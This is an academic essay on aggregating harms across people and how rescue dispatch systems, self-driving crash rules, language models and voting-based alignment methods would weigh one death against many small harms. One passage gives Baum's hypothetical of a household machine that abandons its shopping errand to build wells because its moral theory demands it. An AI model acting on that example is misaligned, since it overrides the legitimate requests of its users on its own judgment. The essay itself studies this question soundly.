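### The claim of whoever will die

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, defends a form of the ex post view with a series of cases that Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines and extends. A comet carries a deadly pathogen towards the United States. One way of stopping it will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other exposes each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million risk of death, and there are several ways this could happen:

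- **Dust.** A dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition.
- **Wheel.** A giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random and kill that person.
- **Guns.** A separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. Here one real person will suffer the whole harm of death, whereas the annoyance of millions of football fans never adds up to a serious harm for any one of them. We can't identify this person yet, but that is no reason to treat their claim as trivial.

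In Guns, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. If we counted an unknown victim's claim only when a death is certain, even a tiny chance that the roulette wheel might jam would change our verdict in Wheel. Steuwer suggests that supporters of the ex post view should instead rank the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and discount the claim in each position by the chance that the person there comes to no harm. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has 63 per cent of a claim against death, the second worst-off 26 per cent, the third 8 per cent, and so on. These percentages add up to 100 because the expected number of deaths is one.

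Steuwer then adds a case where this method fails. In **Gas**, there is a one-in-forty-million chance that every Californian dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still one, but even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. If we discount their claim accordingly, Bob's leg matters more, so we should take the risk. We could avoid this conclusion by adding up the forty million tiny claims, but then it is hard to see why we shouldn't also add up the viewers' claims in Scanlon's transmitter case. Steuwer concludes that the ex post view also neglects some victims we can't identify, though fewer than the ex ante view does.

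Steuwer proposes giving full weight to the claim of anyone whose fate is already settled, even if we can't identify them. If a doctor has two unconscious patients with different diseases and doesn't know which patient has which, she shouldn't pretend that the same treatment is best for both. On this view, we should protect Zeta in her opaque box and the Californian with the genetic predisposition, but not the person whom the wheel will pick. This deals with Rüger's cases, but it makes the timing of a random event very important. The wheel's victim has a claim against certain death if it spun an hour ago and we haven't seen the result, but nobody has such a claim if it is due to spin an hour from now.

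Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects more generally that many supposedly non-aggregative principles are in fact aggregative, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct, because nearly everything we do puts someone at some risk.

### What Harsanyi proved

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published an argument from choice under risk to a weighted sum. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, the argument has three premises:

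1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This means we can assign numbers, or utilities, to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.
2. A moral observer's ranking of prospects also satisfies these axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the observer is too. This is called Pareto indifference.

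It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b. The premises don't determine the weights. To make them all positive, we need a stronger Pareto condition, on which a prospect is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. To make the weights equal, we also need to treat people alike.

An example with two people shows where the sum comes from. In one gamble, a fair coin decides which of Ana and Boris gets a utility of 1, and the other gets 0. In a second gamble, the coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both gambles, so by Pareto indifference the gambles are equally good. If V is the observer's utility, then ½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1) = ½V(1, 1) + ½V(0, 0). Setting V(0, 0) to zero gives V(1, 1) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1), so the value of helping both people is the sum of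 the values of helping each.

With the stronger Pareto condition, we can also use the same premises to argue from acceptable risks to certain deaths. Suppose the pill is sure to kill exactly one of the million people, chosen at random, and to cure everyone else's headache. If all of them would rather take the risk, the gamble is better than doing nothing. For an observer who maximises expected utility, the value of the gamble is the average value of its million possible outcomes, so at least one of those outcomes must be better than doing nothing. The outcomes differ only in who dies, so if we treat people alike, they are all better than doing nothing. Curing 999,999 headaches is then better than doing nothing, even though it kills one identified person. A critic who accepts the gamble but not the identified death has to reject one of the premises.

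Supporters of the ex post view reject the Pareto premise. If we judge each outcome by its worst-off person, helping only one of Ana and Boris always has a value of 0, while the gamble that treats them alike has an expected value of ½, even though both are indifferent between the two options. Consequentialists who use a priority-weighted sum of well-being also reject this premise, at least if people's utilities measure their well-being. Everyone would then be indifferent between a sure 8 and an even chance of 0 or 16, but the square-root formula gives the sure 8 a value of about 2.83 per person and the gamble an expected value of 2.

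Supporters of the ex ante view can keep the Pareto premise but must give up expected utility for the observer. If we judge options by the person with the worst prospects, helping Ana for certain scores 0, as does helping Boris for certain, but tossing a coin between them scores ½. Expected utility theory rules out this ranking, because it doesn't allow a gamble to be better than the best of its possible results. Anyone who thinks it better to toss a coin for a life-saving drug than to choose a recipient has the same reason to reject expected utility for the observer. Supporters of limited aggregation also have reason to reject it, because their choices don't come from a single ranking. Taurek could deny that there is any overall ranking.

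One can also accept all the premises and deny that they support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's results as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). The usual objection, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* takes up, is that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone is cautious and regards an even chance of 0 or 16 units of well-being as no better than a sure 4. We can represent this attitude by taking the square root of well-being as each person's utility. The sum of utilities is then the priority-weighted sum, not total well-being. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's main objections has an answer. But even if the objection about well-being succeeds, the theorem still yields a sum, so the objection doesn't help someone who wants to reject aggregation altogether.

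### Many small risks, one after another

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, sets out the argument about risk and repeated choices that Wu answers. In Wu's version, N is an enormous number:

1. You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-N chance that someone else will die. You may snap, and even ought to, just as you may drive to a pharmacy for someone's aspirin.
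2. You can cure N headaches by snapping your fingers, but one of N other people, chosen at random, will certainly die. If headaches can't outweigh a death, you must not snap.
3. You walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

Pressing any one button is like snapping in the first case, so you may press each of them. But if you press them all, you cure N headaches and one person dies, which the second verdict forbids. Horton also develops the argument for requirements. If you must press each button, it seems you must bring about the result of pressing them all.

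Wu replies that supporters of limited aggregation can evaluate each choice separately or evaluate the whole series, but shouldn't do both. We already need to choose between these perspectives when we ask how much morality can demand of us. Perhaps you must endure one more second of great pain if this would spare a hundred people an hour of it. A billion such choices would add up to more than thirty years of pain, and morality surely can't require that.

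Horton objects to each perspective. If we evaluate each choice separately, you ought to press every button but must not pull a single lever that has the same effect as pressing them all. If we evaluate the series, whether you may press the first button can depend on whether your weak heart will last until the second. Wu points out that each objection assumes the other perspective, but someone who picks one perspective still has to accept its odd result.

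The ex ante view offers another solution. Each of the N people in the second case faces only a one-in-N risk, so their claims are too weak to make the headaches irrelevant, and you may snap. Horton finds it bizarre that headaches could outweigh a random person's death but never an identified person's. Francis thinks that many of us already make this distinction. He estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that we must stop making them. If production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several identified people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

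Francis also tries to repair the ex ante view's neglect of unidentified victims. Suppose we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Removing the risk would save 800 lives on average. But if we discount each New Yorker's claim by the improbability of their death before deciding whether the claim is relevant, none of the eight million claims counts and we save the Texans.

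He solves this by separating three things that we usually treat as one, the strength of a claim. The person's expected loss determines how much a claim adds to the total and how far it can make other claims irrelevant. The worst harm that the person might suffer determines whether the claim itself stays relevant. The New Yorkers' claims therefore count, and they outweigh the Texans'. But one person's tiny risk of death can't make other people's broken fingers irrelevant.

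Francis's formulation gives better answers about large numbers of small risks than the standard ex ante view does, but it lets claims stay relevant very easily. Suppose that anyone whose headache we leave untreated has a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying on the way to a pharmacy. Death is then the worst harm each of them might suffer, so on this formulation their claims are relevant even against a person who is certain to die. Since each claim also adds its holder's whole expected loss, including the headache, enough headaches would again outweigh an identified person's death.

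## How would each view have a machine distribute harm?

A human dispatcher who chooses between two emergency calls may never have to say which principle they followed. Software that makes the same choice needs a rule for comparing the calls, either written in or learned from examples, so whoever builds it takes a side in the dispute about aggregation, even if they don't realise it.

### Where the rule for combining harms goes

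Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages:

- **Evaluation.** The machine identifies the features of each option that matter morally in the context, and works out how good or bad they make the option.
- **Assessment.** It sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones.
- **Decision.** It selects a permissible option and carries it out. Efficiency or a user's preferences can settle the choice here. If no option is permissible, the machine may take the least objectionable one, ask a human or put off acting.

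Their example is a system that must decide whether to censor a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child, but it is in the public domain and historically important. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, censoring scores 1 and leaving the post up scores 2. If it uses only the most decisive consideration for each option, both may score negative, because censoring suppresses a historical document and leaving the post up exposes the child. The result also depends on the assessment rule. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither is permissible.

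The system combines different kinds of value during evaluation, and a utilitarian machine would add up different people's harms at the same stage, giving each option one number. Leximin and limited aggregation need a different arrangement. Since Baum and Slavkovik don't require a single number, a machine could record how each person would fare under each option and leave the comparison to the assessment stage. Limited aggregation requires this later comparison because whether a claim counts depends on competing claims, which belong to other options.

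#### Does the definition favour adding?

Of the minimum, maximum, average and sum, only the sum meets Baum and Slavkovik's conditions on a value aggregation function. Suppose two claims are worth 5 and 3. Adding the second claim to the first must raise the result above 5. The sum rises to 8, but the maximum stays at 5, the average falls to 4 and the minimum falls to 3.

The conditions favour adding but don't require a plain sum. Suppose we value a list without negative entries at its largest entry plus *s*/(*s* + 1), where *s* is the sum of the other entries. The claims of 5 and 3 are then worth 5 + 3/4 = 5.75. This function meets all four conditions, yet 20,000 headaches worth 0.01 each come to only about 1, so they can't outweigh a death worth 100. The definition therefore makes every extra headache count for something, but it doesn't imply that enough headaches would outweigh a death.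 It does exclude Taurek's view that a second person's loss makes the first person's loss no worse, and Baum and Slavkovik acknowledge that Taurek rejects this kind of combining altogether.

The conditions are also incompatible with some of the scales that Baum and Slavkovik suggest, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. If one claim is already worth 1, adding a second positive claim must give a result above 1, so no function can meet all the conditions on that scale. A designer could cap the result at 1, but some extra benefits would then not raise it.

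To handle uncertainty, Baum and Slavkovik propose taking an option's expected value over both the possible contexts and the moral theories under consideration, which is another sum. A machine could calculate it even if none of the theories added up harms across people. But leximin only ranks options, so a designer would first have to turn the ranking into numbers, and different numbers could lead to different decisions. Baum and Slavkovik leave room for methods that don't aggregate in this way.

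### One team and three calls

Suppose an automated rescue system has one team and receives three calls, only one of which the team can answer.

| Call | People affected | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost legs | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Headaches | 20,000 | 0.01 | 200 |

Everyone will have a well-being of 100 if the team helps them. Without help, the first person will have 0, the next five 70 each, and the rest 99.99 each. The three rules work as follows:

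- **Sum.** Estimate what each person would lose without help. Add up the losses for each call, and answer the call with the highest total. The team treats the headaches.
- **Leximin.** For each call, list how well off all 20,006 people would be if the team answered it, starting with the worst off. Compare the first entries, then the second, and so on until one list is ahead. The team prevents the death, because that list starts at 70 and the other two start at 0.
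- **Limited aggregation.** Compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes with, and discard it if it is less than, say, a fifth as strong. Add up the remaining claims and answer the call with the highest total. The headaches drop out, and the team saves the legs by 150 to 100.

To add up losses, the system needs a measure of how large each one is. The smallest losses need the most precise measurement, because the system multiplies them by the largest numbers. On a scale where a death is 100, an error of 0.003 can change where the team goes. If a headache counts as 0.007 instead of 0.01, the headaches total 140 and the team should save the legs.

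Leximin doesn't need this precision, since it depends only on who is worse off than whom. However, the system also needs to know how well off people are apart from the emergency, which an emergency service is unlikely to know about its callers. Suppose one of the 20,000 people has an illness so painful that their well-being is −1 even without the headache. Treating the headaches raises the worst position from −1.01 to −1, so leximin now sends the team to treat them and lets the first person die.

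To apply limited aggregation, the system needs the size of each loss and a threshold. The exact threshold hardly matters here, since any fraction above one ten-thousandth and up to three-tenths leads to the same choice. But the system also needs an accurate list of the calls it will not answer. Suppose a fourth call comes in from 30 people who will each lose a finger, and their claims are 8 each, or 240 in total. Summing the claims now favours helping these 30 people, while leximin and limited aggregation give the same answers as before. If a flood then cuts off the road to the dying person, limited aggregation sends the team to the 30 people.

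This is a practical example of the contraction inconsistency of limited aggregation. A false report about a road the team was not going to take could send the team to the wrong place. Under the other two rules, losing an option the team would have rejected does not change its choice.

Designers also decide a great deal by choosing which options a machine has. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers have found the true moral theory and that engineers have built it into every machine. A family sends its machine to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. The theory requires it to help the people in greatest need, so it is building wells or weaving mosquito nets instead. Machines that maximised total well-being or followed leximin might well leave for the same reason. Baum argues that even a machine with the right morality may fail to meet other legitimate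 demands, such as those of its users or the law. In practice, a dispatch system avoids the problem because it can only choose between calls.

#### What hospitals do in a crisis

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) cites guidelines that a New York State task force wrote in 2015 for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic. Their primary goal was to save the most lives. When every patient who goes without a ventilator faces death, summing harms, leximin and limited aggregation all favour saving the larger number. The guidelines are therefore evidence against tossing a coin, but they don't settle whether saving five legs outweighs saving a life.

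*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* proposes a criterion that moves closer to utilitarianism when welfare is low and closer to Rawls when it is high. This could explain why hospitals focus on total benefit in a crisis and pay more attention to the worst off at other times. But if we applied it to the three calls, worsening conditions would give the team more reason to treat the headaches instead of the dying person. The criterion is more plausible when everyone competing for help has something serious at stake.

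### Crash algorithms

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, has proposed a version of maximin for self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions. In *Ethics for Robots*, he also defends the principle for search and rescue drones. *How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains his rule for collisions. A car with one passenger can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. The figures are each person's chance of survival.

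| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Under maximin, the car brakes, because braking raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05, even though 2.78 fewer people survive on average. If we swap those two chances, the car swerves, although the expected number of survivors with each option hardly changes.

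Leben defends maximin by arguing that people would choose it behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which of the five they will be. But people who assume an equal chance of being any of the five would put their chance of survival at about 24 per cent if the car brakes and 79 per cent if it swerves. They would need a further reason to care more about the lowest individual chance than about their own overall prospects. Rawls offered such reasons for the basic structure of society, where people stand to lose their liberties and opportunities. Those reasons don't obviously apply to chances of surviving a crash, where everyone involved could lose the same thing.

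Another objection to the rule is that survival isn't all that matters in a crash, and someone might want the car to consider how many years each person has left. Leben replies that the payoffs could include this, but according to the post, cars would then need personal data about everyone on the street. The rule might also give people a reason to take fewer precautions, since it protects whoever is most likely to die. The post describes this worry as overstated, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in every other kind of accident.

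Leben's rule for ties is ambiguous in a way that matters only when someone has to program it. Suppose the passenger would have a 0.05 chance of survival if the car swerved, and each of the four pedestrians would have the same chance if it braked. According to the post, the car should then "mask" the tied value and compare the next lowest. If the program deletes every 0.05, only values of 0.99 remain, and the car chooses at random between saving one life and saving four, which follows Taurek. If the program instead deletes one 0.05 from each option, three remain for the pedestrians under braking, so the car swerves to save them. This second version is leximin.

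#### Rules for the whole fleet

In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids software to choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two statements are compatible if we judge the programming ex ante, before anyone knows who will be in which accident, because a policy of reducing injuries can then lower the risk for every road user. The commission itself appeals to an equal reduction in everyone's risk.

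Under the same rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. If the four pedestrians count as uninvolved, Leben's car may not save its passenger by hitting them, however the lowest chances of survival compare. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* also argues that minimising harm is not enough, and that we should distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from those who aren't. This distinction constrains whom we may harm and can be combined with any view about aggregation, but it is hard to apply to pedestrians who stumble into the road.

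A later European standard is less specific. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommends that automated vehicles reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users (quoted in Reed et al., 2021). If we read this as a limit on total harm, a manufacturer could meet it while increasing harm to cyclists, provided that harm to drivers and pedestrians fell by at least as much.

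Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tried to avoid choosing a single theory. In a press release on Presseportal, Franziska Poszler says that relying on traditional ethical theories "led to a dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. Their software instead compares many possible manoeuvres by the risks involved. This is closer to ordinary driving, where a car constantly shifts small risks by moving slightly left or right. But if one manoeuvre is safer for a cyclist and another for the passenger, the software still needs a way to combine or compare the risks to each person.

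### What language models do with such choices

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't usually program in a rule for combining harms. Researchers have to infer one from a model's choices, and their method can keep them from detecting some rules.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates a model's exchange rates between lives. It treats each outcome as a quantity of something, such as a number of lives in a given country, and fits a logarithmic curve to the values that the model's choices imply. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The sum, leximin and limited aggregation all rule out these differences in value, since none of them allows a person's nationality to affect the strength of their claim.

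The method can't show whether a model would let headaches outweigh a death, because the researchers chose to fit a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from ten cases to a hundred adds as much value as going from one to ten. Each further step takes ten times as many cases, but as long as the curve rises at all, it has no upper limit, so a large enough number of headaches will always outweigh one death. A model that never let headaches outweigh a death would fit the curve badly.

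It is also doubtful that such values belong to the model as a whole. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeats the exercise in several deployment contexts with 50 outcomes, including one death averted in each of seven regions, and finds that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models do better work when an outcome they seem to value more, such as saving 60 people, depends on it, and finds no such effect in 8,400 blind comparisons of quality. So a model may consistently choose one outcome over another in a questionnaire without that preference affecting the rest of its behaviour.

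#### Saving the larger number

All ten models in *CORDA* (2026) pulled a lever that killed one person to save five in more than 90 per cent of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone, nine of the ten chose inaction in more than half of the runs, even when explicitly instructed to follow utilitarian reasoning. Everyone in these cases faces death, so the lever result fits any rule that favours saving the larger number. The pushing result concerns how the harm comes about. Neither result tests whether smaller harms can add up.

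*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed most when the scenario strongly suggested a numerical or harm-minimising answer, so their agreement may reflect familiarity with that type of question. Sensitivity to numbers can also depend on how researchers present the case. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B became more likely to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost improved, but this effect almost disappeared when the scenario was presented as an image. Gemini-2.5-flash responded to the ratio in both formats.

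#### Lesser harms

Experiments with lesser harms come closer to the disputed cases. *ManagerBench* (2025) has models choose between an operational benefit and avoiding harm to people. Every model became less likely to choose the harmful option as the share of people affected rose, so the number harmed influenced their choices, contrary to what Taurek's view would imply. A larger benefit made GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models more likely to choose the harmful option, but made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Because the benefit was operational, the results don't show how the models would weigh one person's serious harm against small benefits to many others.

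*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences on a user's behalf, including waiting and pain. It defined the price of each inconvenience as the amount at which a model accepted half the time. For a moderately painful stimulus, the price was between €1 and €5 for Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and almost €150 for GPT-4o. Mixtral refused at every price. In the rescue case, lowering the value of a headache by 30 per cent changed which choice the sum favoured. If the prices models put on a minor pain can differ by a factor of 30 or more, two systems that both add up harms could easily send the team to different places.

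One recent result looks more like limited aggregation. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) examines how models allocate tasks when the more accurate choice is not the one people would enjoy more. When the stakes were high, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose accuracy in every such conflict. They may treat enjoyment as irrelevant when an error would be serious, but a model that added accuracy and enjoyment together, with a large enough weight on accuracy, would make the same choices.

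Small harms don't always lose this way. In a case from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models had to decide whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Some GPT-4 and Claude models reversed their preference when the researchers added that someone had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety". A model that reacts so strongly to one added phrase may not be applying a stable rule about the size of harms.

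*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on conflicts between moral principles, presenting each conflict at six levels of severity and in two orders. When the twelve results for each pair of principles were averaged, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent moral ranking, but this was an artefact of the averaging. Such averaging is a particular problem for limited aggregation, which implies that the priority between two claims can change with their severity, because an average over all severities would hide that change.

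We can't infer how a model combines harms to different people from how it combines facts about one person. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) analyses 29,134 choices by ten models and finds that they mostly add up a person's good and bad acts, giving extra weight to extreme ones. Someone who rejects adding harms across people could still judge one person's record this way.

A more direct test would ask a model to choose between preventing one death and preventing ten headaches, then a thousand, then ten million, and repeat this with fingers and legs. If some number of headaches changed the model's choice, it would not be following leximin or limited aggregation. Adding and removing the option of preventing a death would help to tell those two rules apart, since only a model following limited aggregation should change its choice between the legs and the fingers when that option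 is added.

### Machines that can't talk to each other

In the cases so far, one machine has controlled the outcome. When several machines control it together, the result of one machine's choice also depends on what the others have yet to do. Baum proposed his amendments for situations of this kind, so that a consequentialist can assess one agent's option before the other agents have acted. Baum and Slavkovik don't apply the amendments to groups of machines, so what follows is an inference from that general idea.

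Suppose two identical rescue drones can't communicate. One drone is enough to save the dying person, and one is enough to save the five legs. If they split up, they satisfy claims worth 250. If both go to the legs, they satisfy claims worth 150, and if both go to the dying person, 100. Once both have gone to the legs, each has acted wrongly by the objective criterion, since either could have saved a life by going the other way. But a drone can't use that criterion to choose where to go if it has no information about where the other is going.

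Under an aggregative amendment, a drone might value the situation that each option leaves to the other drone by treating the other's two options as equally likely and taking the average:

- **Going to the legs:** ½ × 150 + ½ × 250 = 200
- **Going to the dying person:** ½ × 100 + ½ × 250 = 175

Both drones run the same calculation and go to save the legs, so the person dies although the drones could have saved everyone. The calculation wrongly assumes even odds on where the other drone will go, when identical programs make identical choices. A non-aggregative rule might instead reject any option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other drone does. Here that rule rejects nothing, because it is always best for each drone to go where the other doesn't.

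Changing how the drones combine harms across people changes who is abandoned, but it doesn't make the drones coordinate. If each drone judges its options by the worst-off person in the worst case, both go to the dying person, because the alternative risks leaving someone at 0 instead of 70. All five people then lose a leg.

Randomising raises the expected value. If each drone independently goes to the legs with probability *p*, the expected value is 150*p*² + 100(1 − *p*)² + 500*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0.6, where it is 190, compared with 150 if both always go to the legs. But there is still a 36 per cent chance that both go to the legs and the dying person gets no help. It would be better to number the drones at the factory and send odd numbers to the most serious call and even numbers to the next. With one odd and one even drone, this achieves the full 250 without any communication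 during the emergency.

Letting the machines talk to each other would also solve the problem, but if they run on language models, it could change their moral judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models judged moral dilemmas in a more utilitarian way when they discussed them in groups of two or three than when they judged them alone.

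## Can a machine settle the matter by combining people's opinions?

If designers can't agree on how to weigh one death against thousands of headaches, they could ask the public. The machine would follow some combination of people's moral judgments, and no designer would have to choose a moral theory. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses three reasons for doing this: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may not want to work through ethical questions themselves, and a crowd may judge better than an individual.

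The first and third reasons conflict. To claim that crowds reach better moral answers, we need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, but the first reason for combining opinions was to avoid having designers impose such a standard. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, also doubts that crowds are wise about ethics. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote will produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics.

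### Adding up votes without adding up harms

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines people's opinions, from moral aggregation, which combines an option's harms and other morally relevant features.

In the survey that Voorhoeve reported, about 64 per cent of respondents gave answers that fit limited aggregation. If all the respondents voted on a rule for the automated rescue team, limited aggregation would win a majority. Adding up opinions would then produce a machine that ignores 20,000 headaches. Conversely, an official could install the plain sum, which adds up harms, without asking anyone.

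The distinction is easier to miss if people vote on cases instead of rules. Suppose each of the 20,006 people behind the three calls votes for the team to answer their own call. The people with headaches win by 20,000 votes to 6, even if most of the voters would have chosen limited aggregation as a general rule. This vote gives a headache and a death the same weight, which not even a utilitarian would do. Robinson separates disagreements about what people want from disagreements about what is right, and people make a moral judgment only when they vote on what is right.

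### Where the moral choice goes

Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation and "merely relocates it". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before combining opinions, designers must decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them.
2. Different decisions can lead to machines that behave very differently.
3. None of these decisions is morally neutral, so each needs a moral justification.
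4. So designers who hand a moral question to a collective procedure have still made moral choices, often in a place where they are harder to see.

The three decisions come from Seth Baum, who calls them standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is difficult to decide. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and excluding these children could change the result where the young and old disagree. Future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive now, but they can't answer a survey. Designing a car to learn how fast to drive from its passengers is also a decision about standing, because it leaves out everyone else who suffers from the car's pollution. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13 per cent depending on how they were programmed.

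To measure people's opinions, the designer has to choose which ones to collect. Under one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the machine. Someone who now thinks that headaches can never outweigh a death might change their mind after studying Norcross's chain of small steps, so the designer has to decide whether to use their current opinion or the revised one.

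Designers can't leave these decisions to the procedure, because someone has to make them before it can start. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

#### One set of ballots, three winners

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on the third decision, using an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. We can let the options be three rules for the rescue team.

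| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum | Leximin | Limited aggregation |
| 4 | Sum | Limited aggregation | Leximin |
| 9 | Leximin | Limited aggregation | Sum |
| 4 | Limited aggregation | Sum | Leximin |
| 2 | Limited aggregation | Leximin | Sum |

Three well-known voting methods give three different results:

- **Instant runoff.** We eliminate the option with the fewest first choices, which is limited aggregation with 6, and transfer its votes. The sum then beats leximin by 12 to 11.
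- **Borda count.** Each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Limited aggregation wins with 25 points, ahead of leximin with 24 and the sum with 20.
- **Ranked pairs.** We compare the options two at a time. The sum beats leximin by 12 to 11, leximin beats limited aggregation by 13 to 10, and limited aggregation beats the sum by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so we drop the narrowest one, and leximin wins.

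The team therefore treats the headaches, saves the legs or prevents the death, depending on how we count the same ballots.

The Borda count also has the problem we found in limited aggregation. Limited aggregation wins when all three are on the ballot, but if we remove the sum, leximin beats it by 13 to 10.

A fourth method is to draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which set the chances so that no other option or lottery beats the chosen lottery on average in pairwise votes. Here leximin would get a 7 in 11 chance, the sum 3 in 11, and limited aggregation, the Borda winner, only 1 in 11.

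### The case for voting methods

Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who want developers to use the methods of social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from individual preferences. Conitzer and colleagues expect these methods to make systems fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions.

Conitzer and colleagues also point out that developers already combine people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. When people disagree, fitting the reward model resolves the disagreement, whether or not anyone has thought about how. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking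 a jury to rank the possible responses and combining the rankings by a rule the developers have chosen openly.

Social choice theory can expose faults in such rules. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant with 48 per cent of the vote. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so a reward model can have a similar fault. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies. They also report a repair that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

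Other choices involve a trade-off. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by pretending to rate the response 0. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But the median would also be 6 if the first person's rating of 0 were sincere. It resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly the minority objects, so someone who worries about grave harms to a few people may not want to use it.

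The two sides are closer than this suggests. Conitzer and colleagues say that the questions needing careful thought include who should give feedback and how to collect and weigh it. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but, following Amartya Sen, they want to leave some matters to individuals. If someone wants their own phone to block nudity, other users' opinions shouldn't matter. Leaving the choice to individuals doesn't settle where to send the rescue team, since sending it to one caller takes it away from another.

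### Can we treat claims fairly instead?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main challenge in alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that aligning a system with its user's intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are affected and has the wrong kind of justification. On their account, a system should follow principles that result from fair processes, which makes it possible to justify the system publicly.

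Such a process differs from counting votes because it can require people to give reasons that others could accept. A caller with a headache could vote for the team to come, but would struggle to justify that vote to the dying caller. In that respect, the approach resembles Scanlon's.

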